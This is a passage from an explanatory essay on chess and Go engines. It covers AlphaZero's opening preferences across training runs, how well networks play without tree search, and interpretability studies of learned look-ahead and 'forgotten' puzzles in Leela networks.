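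Shortly before this, between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the value output had learned roughly what the pieces are worth. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn such concepts before it can recognise a good opening. In the invented Go example, too, the value output improves first, and the prior then climbs quickly.

Human play changed in the opposite direction. McGrath and colleagues compared the two by measuring the spread of White's first moves in bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of equally likely moves with the same spread.

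| | Bits | Equally likely first moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with every first move and discarded most of them during training, the opposite of humans, who started with e4 and slowly added others. This comparison has limits. The early human record is small. The earlier, longer version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports only 135 recorded games from before 1800. The human data also combine many players who already knew how to play, while AlphaZero's include the games it played as a beginner. Some of AlphaZero's remaining variety also comes from the training method, since noise and random move selection leave every first move with some probability.

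Deeper in an opening, a single network can be much narrower than human players. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White's third move brings a bishop to b5. Black's main replies are a knight to f6, called the Berlin defence, and a pawn to a6. Many players today think them equally good, though for many years they considered the Berlin slightly worse. Kramnik was the first to champion it at the top level. Four training runs of AlphaZero ended with these priors:

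| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly prefers one move, but which one depends on the run. The selection rule helps explain how this preference can last. When two moves have equal values, the search divides its visits in proportion to their priors, and the policy then trains on those visits, so the loop does not correct an uneven preference.

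### Sacrifices and rook's pawns

Silver and colleagues printed ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, and all ten begin with well-known human openings. AlphaZero played the Berlin Defence in both of its games as Black. As White, it reached the Queen's Indian Defence six times and the French Defence twice.

The play becomes less conventional after that. In four of the six Queen's Indian games, AlphaZero had given up a pawn by the ninth move. In one of these, it then let Black's king take a knight on move 19. AlphaZero continued with unhurried moves, such as bringing a rook to the centre, and was behind by the usual count of piece values until move 39. In one of the French games, its king captured a piece on move 16 and then moved forward to e3 with both queens still on the board. Players normally keep the king behind its pawns until the queens are gone.

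AlphaZero also advances its rook's pawns, at the edges of the board, unusually often. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied its games for their book *Game Changer* and found that it tended to play on the flanks with moves such as a4 and h4, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). In all eight printed games with White, AlphaZero's h-pawn reached h4, by move 25 in six of them. In seven of the eight, AlphaZero had castled on that side, so the pawn came from in front of its own king. Players learn to be wary of advancing such a pawn, because it can't move back to protect the king. But ten games that the developers picked to print can't be used to estimate how often AlphaZero plays like this.

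The objective allows such play, but AlphaZero still values material. McGrath and colleagues worked out how much each piece contributes to its value output, and by 128,000 training steps the figures were close to textbook values. Later in training, it learns when other factors outweigh material.

Kramnik saw this in games between versions from different stages of the same training run. The version from step 64,000 gave up material for long-term attacks whose danger the version from step 32,000 underestimated. The later version won 79 of their 100 games and lost one. The version from step 128,000 could sometimes accept the same kind of sacrifice, defend well and win with the extra material. Some of the sacrifices therefore worked only because the opponent could not yet defend against them.

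### Ideas missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find new ideas without deciding in advance what to look for, because picking out odd moves by eye finds only what a human already considers odd. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, chose different moves. The difference suggests that the choice of move depends on something the program learned late in training.

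For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several that it rejected. As the network processes a position, it produces thousands of internal numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the space of these numbers along which the chosen line scores higher than the rejected ones at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

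z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero. If AlphaZero chose its line in order to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. They call each such direction a concept.

The method produces many directions, and most are useless. To filter them, the researchers first checked whether the concept each one represents could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

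The researchers then tested whether the concepts were new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw positions covered nearly the same number, 728 and 730, so the gap did not arise simply because AlphaZero's games were more varied on the board. Next, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones, however many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts remaining after earlier filtering.

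The test measures novelty relative to human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. The network trained only on its own games, so it may represent human positions in less detail, which could account for part of the gap. The test also can't show that no human has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that the ingredients are often familiar and say the combination is new.

In one example, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it with a pawn on h6. Provoking a pawn move like this is an old trick, but several moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop and goes on developing its pieces. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak enough for White to be better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

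Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts without being told what they were. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but not strong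 evidence.

The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned mainly to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level look for such moves anyway.

### Which record a forecaster needs

An answer in this study counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the puzzles also tested forecasting. Before studying AlphaZero's solutions, four of the world's best-informed players predicted its move a quarter of the time, in positions chosen for being unlike human play. After studying about a dozen of its solutions, they predicted nearly half. The scores don't show whether the players had understood the plans or learned to recognise the pattern. Either way, they needed examples of AlphaZero's own play, which no collection of human games could have supplied.

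A move can therefore be unlike those in human games but similar to those the system has played before. The system's past games can also predict its openings better than its objective can. Suppose forecasters try to predict how the network in run 2, playing without search, will reply to the Ruy Lopez, and it plays the Berlin.

| Basis of the forecast | Probability of the Berlin | Log score |
|---|---|---|
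| Current human opinion | about 49% | −0.71 |
| The objective alone | about 49% | −0.71 |
| The final prior in run 2 | 92.8% | −0.07 |
| The final prior in run 1 | 5.5% | −2.90 |

The prior from run 2, which summarises that run's recent training games, predicts which of the two moves AlphaZero will play in that run. The objective and human opinion do not distinguish between them. The prior from run 1 gives a much worse prediction than knowing nothing about AlphaZero, even though it comes from the same program with the same objective.

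Predictions based on a program's past games also depend on the stage of training those games come from. A forecaster who had AlphaGo Zero's games from hour 10 would expect a weak corner move that the program later gave up. In the invented Go example, the new move appears about 5% of the time in the games of round 1, and two rounds later the search gives it 86% of the visits. For that short period, the move is rare in both human games and the program's own, so to predict it a forecaster would have to work out that it wins more often.

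## How well the trained network plays when search is removed

Self-play trains a network to pick the moves its search chose, so a well-trained network should play many of those moves without search. Researchers test how well the network plays alone by switching off the search and having the program play the move the network rates most probable.

### AlphaGo Zero's network alone

Silver and colleagues tested the final version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, with and without search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with the network alone. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the same network with search.

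The network is still a strong player. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. The formula gives AlphaGo Zero's bare network an expected score of 37% against that version and about 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol.

### Chess networks with no search, one step and 400 simulations

Ruoss and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess, using a 2020 version of AlphaZero and a Leela Chess Zero network called T82. They also tested a method between the bare policy and a tree search, in which the program tries each legal move, has the network estimate the value of the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Monroe and colleagues tested a newer Leela network with both the bare policy and this method. The two tournaments shared an agent whose rating anchored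 both scales, so the figures are roughly comparable.

| Network | Policy alone | Comparing values after each legal move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, newer network | 2374 | 2466 | not tested |

A search of only 400 simulations adds 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. AlphaGo Zero gained far more from search, but it had time for thousands of simulations per move, and rating gaps in Go and chess are not directly comparable.

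Comparing values after each legal move is one step of look-ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do this as a depth-one search, although other researchers usually call them searchless. The extra step adds between 92 and 215 points in the table. It also raises the newer Leela network's score on a set of 10,000 puzzles from 93.5% to 97.2%.

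A better network reduces the need for search but doesn't remove it. The newer Leela network is 278 rating points stronger than an older one used in tournaments when both play from the policy alone. Monroe and colleagues measured an advantage of a little over 100 points when both use full search. Search probably corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes, though frequent draws between strong engines also shrink rating gaps.

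Search can add almost nothing when the networks are poor. Ye and colleagues trained small networks on positions from 100,000 games. Adding a search of 100 simulations per move raised the rating only from 1467 to 1469. The value network reached only 1078 when it chose moves by comparing positions, so the search was relying on bad evaluations.

### A network that copies Stockfish's evaluations

The agent that Ruoss and colleagues trained themselves is the distilled network that copies Stockfish, so it did not learn from self-play. To produce the evaluations, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Stockfish reports an advantage c in hundredths of a pawn, which the team converted to a chance of winning:

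chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn gives 59%. The team divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin from a position and a move. During a game, a move's score is the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

Scoring every legal move is also close to one step of look-ahead, although the network has to estimate each move's consequences from the position before it. Ruoss and colleagues trained another small network to predict Stockfish's best move directly. With equal amounts of training data, it was about 250 points weaker than the networks that predict values. They suspect that this is mainly because a single best move carries less information than an evaluation does.

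The large agent solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorising positions can't explain the result. In the tournament, the agent was still weaker than its teacher, with a rating of 2299 compared with 2711 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move.

### Why one agent has ratings of 2895 and 2299

The agent earned a rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against people on Lichess, and a rating of 2299 in 228 games there, nearly all against other programs. Its tournament rating is also 2299 because the team set the tournament's scale to give the agent that number, so it does not independently confirm the lower Lichess rating.

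Part of the difference may come from separate pools of opponents, since people on Lichess rarely play programs. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a critique on an online forum, adds that people who choose to play a strong bot probably differ from typical players. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such agents because almost all the evidence of how they perform against people comes from fast online games.

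People also resign lost games, while programs play on, and the agent sometimes struggled to finish games it was winning. The team had labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In one game, a smaller version of the agent could have forced mate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Because the agent had no memory of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between winning plans until it made a mistake. To address this, the team checked with Stockfish whenever the agent's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish's scores agreed, the agent played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The agent therefore had some help from search in finishing won games.

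The network also made tactical mistakes that programs exploit more reliably than people do. Strong players who studied its games found that it usually lost to programs because of a single blunder. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3. White then moved a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to capture it. A search of two moves, one by each side, would have reached this reply.

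The same reviewers described the agent's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices for long-term gain. The agent also advanced pawns on the edges of the board, as recent neural engines do. In one game as Black, it pushed its h-pawn to h3 in three consecutive moves, reaching it on move 12. Some of its sacrifices were unsound. In one game, it gave up a knight to expose the enemy king. Stockfish evaluated the move as a mistake, but the opponent blundered six moves later and lost.

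### From mate in one to mate in five

Positions with a forced mate allow a more exact test, because a program can check every move. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network's policy on 20,000 positions for each length of mate up to four moves, and on 4,465 mates in five. The shorter mates came from the test set in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). A position counted as solved only if the network kept a forced mate at every move until the end.

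| Length of mate | Solved | Estimated chance of finding the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the network's chance of finding the first move. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so the estimate for mates in five is their success rate (58.0%) divided by the rate for mates in four (77.2%). This assumes that the remaining position is as hard as a typical mate in four. On these estimates, longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong and have first moves that are harder to find.

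This test counts a move as a failure if it wins slowly without forcing mate. The network's objective gives no extra reward for a quick win, so some failures may not be mistakes by that objective. But on a broader set of 100,000 puzzles, the network usually did not evaluate its position as winning when it chose a wrong move. On a scale from −1 to 1, its median evaluation was 0.02 in the positions it got wrong but solved after further training, and 0.18 in the other positions it got wrong.

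The missed move was the network's second choice in 71% of the positions the network got wrong, and in about three quarters of them it had a prior probability of at least 15%. Under the selection rule, a search would try a move with that prior within its first few simulations, but it would need good evaluations of the positions that follow to choose the move.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, White can mate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%, so without search it plays the capture on g7. A single step of look-ahead would correct the error, because the mate ends the game and gives the program an exact result.

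Puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further on puzzle solutions, its score on the broader puzzle set rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating in full games fell by 258 points.

### KataGo against perfect play

Some Go endgames divide into small separate areas that a computer can solve exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 such problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The study also used modified versions from Müller's earlier work, which have clearer boundaries between the areas, and larger sets of positions built from some of the problems. A move counted as correct if the exact solver confirmed that it kept the best possible result.

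| Positions | Number | Strong network alone | With a search of 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On the hardest positions, a small search removed nearly two fifths of the network's errors, but the set has only 22 problems, so this amounts to about three more problems solved. A much weaker KataGo network gained less from the same search, improving from 40.0% to 43.6% on the original problems.

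Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, the search selected a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, only one move wins, but after 25,600 visits nearly all the visits were going to a losing move.

More search did not help here because KataGo's evaluations were too inaccurate to distinguish winning moves from losing ones. Averaging more evaluations doesn't correct the error if they are all wrong in the same direction. A search can correct it by reaching the end of the game, where the result is certain, but these endgames can last more than 60 moves. In matches against the solver from the perfect-game positions, KataGo with 500 visits kept the win 90.8% of the time.

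### Unfamiliar positions and changed rules

A network may also play well only in positions that resemble its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move. They used the data from Ruoss and colleagues but removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed, and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

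| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Positions with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network mostly followed the rules on the puzzles with promoted pieces. Its four illegal moves there all involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its own king. One was a queen move that would have been checkmate if it had not exposed the network's own king to check.

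Move quality is harder to compare. Each puzzle has essentially one good move, so the small drop there is good evidence that the network's tactics carried over. In a starting position, many moves are about equally good, so a match rate of 22.7% is weak evidence of how well the network plays. The same may be true of positions with many extra knights, where White probably has many ways to win.

Full games give a clearer result. The team entered the network in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, it finished 115 points above Stockfish's level 2. It finished 124 points below the same level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network's difficulty was not limited to the opening moves. The Lichess rating of the smallest agent from Ruoss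 and colleagues showed a similar drop, from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960.

Against the mixture of people and bots on Lichess, however, the network of Mészáros and colleagues had almost the same rating in both games, 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Stockfish searches for the best move in either game, but the researchers suggest that people, like the network, rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces handicap both sides.

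The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished last, behind every level of a Stockfish variant that supports the Horde rules. It won 31 of 250 games as White and about 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table gives 76 as the total for both colours.) Black's objective in Horde is new to the network, though its tendency to capture pieces still helps. Programmers can write a new winning condition into a search, but this network has no input for one and would need further training.

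### Which novel moves survive

These experiments measure strength and accuracy, but none of them tests which of a program's novel moves the network still plays without search, so that has to be inferred.

Removing search probably has the least effect on novel moves that depend on a general judgement of the position. KataGo's network gives move 37 a probability of 25% before any search, though an agent that always plays the network's most probable move would play it only if no other move had a higher probability. The agent that copied Stockfish made sacrifices and advanced its edge pawns, which also suggests that a network can play in an unusual style without a tree search. Its evaluations came from a search-based engine, so its games are only indirect evidence about judgements learned in self-play.

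Without search, trained networks are much less reliable at finding moves that work only because of a long, exact sequence. The falling accuracy on longer mates, the blunders against programs and the missed Go endgame wins all support this. The networks still find some of these moves, and the Leela network solves more than half of the mates in five.

A likely reason is that general patterns recur more often than exact sequences. Self-play produces many positions where an advanced edge pawn turns out well, and training can combine their results. But a long sequence that works in one position may fail if a single piece stands on a different square, so examples from similar positions can mislead the network, while a search checks the actual position.

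How recently the search found a move should also affect how well the network plays without search. In the invented Go example, the network takes 11 rounds to catch up with the search. If someone removed the search during that time, the program would go back to the old move, even though the new one requires no long calculation.

A direct test would start with moves that the full program plays but to which a model of human play assigns very low probability. Researchers could record whether the network chooses each move without search, and how many moves ahead the full program had to search before it ranked that move first.

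## Look-ahead inside the network, and the cases where it is overruled

A network that finds the first move of a mate in five without tree search may have recognised a familiar pattern, or it may have worked through later moves within a single run of its layers. In the second case, turning off tree search would leave a policy-only agent that still looks ahead to some extent.

### Looking for a later move in the activations

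Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's T82 network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. T82 is a distilled network trained on the search results of an earlier Leela model. It has 15 layers and keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then updates each square separately. The policy output scores a move using only the activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves.

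The researchers needed positions that are hard to solve at a glance, so they took 900,000 Lichess puzzles, discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, and kept those that T82 solved. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

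In one test, the researchers made a small change to a puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that greatly affected T82's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran T82 on the original puzzle with one square's activations in one layer replaced by those from the changed version. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this drop takes a probability of 50% down to 13%.) Replacing the activations of the most influential remaining square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, T82's choice of the knight move depends heavily on activations at h4, where the rook doesn't land until White's next turn.

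Another test cuts a single attention link. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting only that link, one of the head's 4,096 links between squares, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, cutting the single link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so T82 must have other ways to find the move.

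Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that predicts the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the swapping and cutting tests show that T82 does use information from this square. The 92% also depends on the choice of puzzles, since each puzzle has one clearly best line and T82 had already solved them all.

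### Patterns, look-ahead and search

These tests don't show how the network arrived at the information. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by a forum writer using the name p.b., argues that the network could have learned a very large number of patterns that each span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include whether the rook can reach h4, so disturbing the activations at h4 would disrupt the pattern too. The distinction matters for novel moves because a general procedure for looking ahead could work in positions unlike any in the training data, while learning a pattern requires many similar examples.

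To test the idea, p.b. used composed chess problems, which don't look like positions from normal games, and kept 1,895 with only one winning first move. If the network chooses that move because it has worked out the mate, its value output should also show a near-certain win. The network chose the winning move in just over half of the problems. In the mates where it did, it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, regardless of the mate's length, compared with about 30% in the mates where it missed the winning move. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to around zero even when the network chose the winning move.

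Jenner replied that these problems may be too hard, and that the network may often pick the right first move only because it looks natural. Removing puzzles that a weaker network could solve was meant to exclude such lucky choices. But Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. accepts that the results would fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

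Look-ahead also differs from search, which compares several lines. A network that follows one promising line and falls back on a safe move if the line fails is looking ahead but not searching. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025) did, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using puzzles in which T82 splits its probability about evenly between two first moves. Disturbing the square where the third move of one line lands often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the lines compete and moves beyond the first affect the outcome. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seems to be near the network's limit. The study does not distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, since two competing patterns could produce the same result.

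Lin and colleagues traced the computation in more detail in BT4, a stronger Leela network. They approximated each layer with thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, is active on squares that an opposing rook defends. For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most influenced the probability BT4 gave that move. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features, and less than 2% when the network strongly favoured one move. BT4 therefore processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. Both a search and a network that scores each move by its own patterns would need something like this, so the result doesn't settle whether BT4 searches.

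The same study explains part of an error described earlier, in which the network gives a mate in one on h7 less probability than a cautious pawn capture on g7. When Lin and colleagues altered the activations as if a black rook defended h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 29% to 9%, which makes good chess sense. But removing a white pawn on g2 that has no part in the mate raised the probability of the mating move to 92%, and switching off only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 91%. They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence here. This is a single position, but a study of T82 found a similar problem in thousands of puzzles.

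### Correct moves that the last layers drop

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested which move T82 would choose if its computation stopped early by switching off every layer after a given point and passing the activations to the policy output. In one puzzle that T82 solves with a knight sacrifice, the output favours captures after the early layers, a losing queen check after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move after layer 12. The full network assigns the sacrifice a probability of 88%.

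In a tournament between these shortened networks, the version that stopped after layer 10 was rated 1082, the version missing only the last layer 1670, and the full network 2268. The last layer therefore greatly improves play overall, but it makes the choice worse in some puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output.

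They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using the filters of Jenner and colleagues to remove easy ones. They also required the full network to give more than 50% to each of the winning side's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played. So T82 can finish these combinations but doesn't play the first move. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3% of them, the network instead plays a quiet move. The filters partly explain the share of sacrifices, because they keep puzzles that a weak network misses, and a weak network often misses sacrifices. But in a broader set of 10,000 puzzles without these filters, 57% of forgotten puzzles still involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

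Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests to check whether the look-ahead inside the network had failed in these positions. The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

This doesn't prove that look-ahead put the correct move first in the earlier layers, because those layers tend to favour aggressive moves and could rank a sacrifice first for that reason alone. A stricter test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the swapping test had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led just before the last layer. Cutting the layer-12 link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting the head's other links. Cutting both the layer-12 link and a similar one in layer 13 removed it in 44.4%. These are minimum figures,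 because the information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead clearly contributes in many of these puzzles, but for more than half of them, the test doesn't show that the network needed it.

### What the value output and the training search favour

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it actually chose. This sounds as if the network knows the answer and plays something else, but the comparison requires running it again on each of the two new positions. In the puzzle position itself, the value output agrees with the policy that there is no clear win:

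| Average chance of winning | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| In the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After the correct first move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The network therefore detects most of these wins only after the program has made the first move. In the composed problems, the value output was only about ten percentage points higher when the network found the winning move, but in this table the difference is 41 points. That fits Jenner's reply in the argument about learned search, although the solved puzzles may also have started from better positions.

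Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the network was doing exactly what it was trained to do, since its policy learned to match a search's visit counts and not to solve puzzles. They ran the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits, while the network's median probability for the move was only 15.9%. These positions probably never came up in training, since they would have pushed the network towards the sacrifice.

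The last layer often moves the network away from that target. When the network's probabilities are treated as forecasts of the search's visits, their average log score on forgotten puzzles falls from −1.72 before the last layer to −2.22 after it. On solved puzzles, the score rises from −1.03 to −0.52. Across the two sets, the correct move becomes the network's first choice at the last layer in about 5,500 puzzles and stops being its first choice in about 3,800.

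Tree search during play corrects nearly all the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela program on the forgotten puzzles with different search limits. They then repeated the test with priors taken from just before the last layer.

| Search limit (positions) | Correct first move, normal priors | Correct first move, priors from before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
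| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% is true by definition, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the network's first choice is wrong. The search quickly finds the correct move because its prior is typically around 16% and the value output for the resulting position is favorable.

### Steering away from safe play

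Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves overrides the sacrifices. To measure this preference, they used Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose handwritten evaluation includes terms for king safety and threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each term on average. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

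They then tried to reverse the shift. Using positions from games between chess engines, they calculated which change to the activations would make the full network give higher priority to reducing the opponent's threats. Just before the last layer, they pushed the activations of every square in the opposite direction. They chose the term, the layer and the strength of the push using the set of 10,000 puzzles, where the push raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%: 519 puzzles were newly solved and 129 were no longer solved. With the same settings, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

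Pushes in random directions were much less effective. The researchers also checked whether the safety terms merely stand in for a preference for moves such as captures and checks. Such a preference explained some of the effect, but three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than it could account for.

The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it makes steering look more useful than it is. The network had originally failed all of these puzzles, so steering could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover moves the network had already found. It makes the network more aggressive, which tends to help in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice or an attack. It could affect full games quite differently. When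 Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles, its puzzle score rose but its rating in games fell.

### What each forecaster would predict

In a forgotten puzzle, predicting the network's move from the goal of winning gives the sacrifice, because it wins, while predicting from similarity to the training data gives a quiet move, because giving up material usually loses in ordinary training positions. When the network plays without search, it never chooses the sacrifice in these puzzles, so the goal-based prediction is always wrong.

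Suppose there are 31 legal moves. The goal-attribution forecaster gives the sacrifice 90% and divides the rest evenly. The data-similarity forecaster gives a particular quiet move 60% and the sacrifice 10%. These forecasts are invented, but the frequencies in the second column come from the search tests with normal priors. If the program plays that quiet move whenever it misses the sacrifice, the average log scores are:

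| Search limit (positions) | Plays the sacrifice | Goal attribution | Data similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | −5.70 | −0.51 |
| 8 | 53.7% | −2.70 | −1.47 |
| 32 | 78.3% | −1.32 | −1.91 |
| 128 | 92.0% | −0.55 | −2.16 |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | −0.16 | −2.29 |

Every row uses the same network and objective. Goal attribution becomes the better way to predict the program's moves somewhere between 8 and 32 positions of search, because by then the program usually finds the move that serves the objective.

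The example favors the data-similarity forecaster, which nobody has tested on these puzzles. In nearly a third of them the network's move is not quiet, and in the rest the forecaster would still have to predict which quiet move the network plays. The result also depends on which positions count as similar. A record of T82's play in other tactical puzzles would show that it often does sacrifice.

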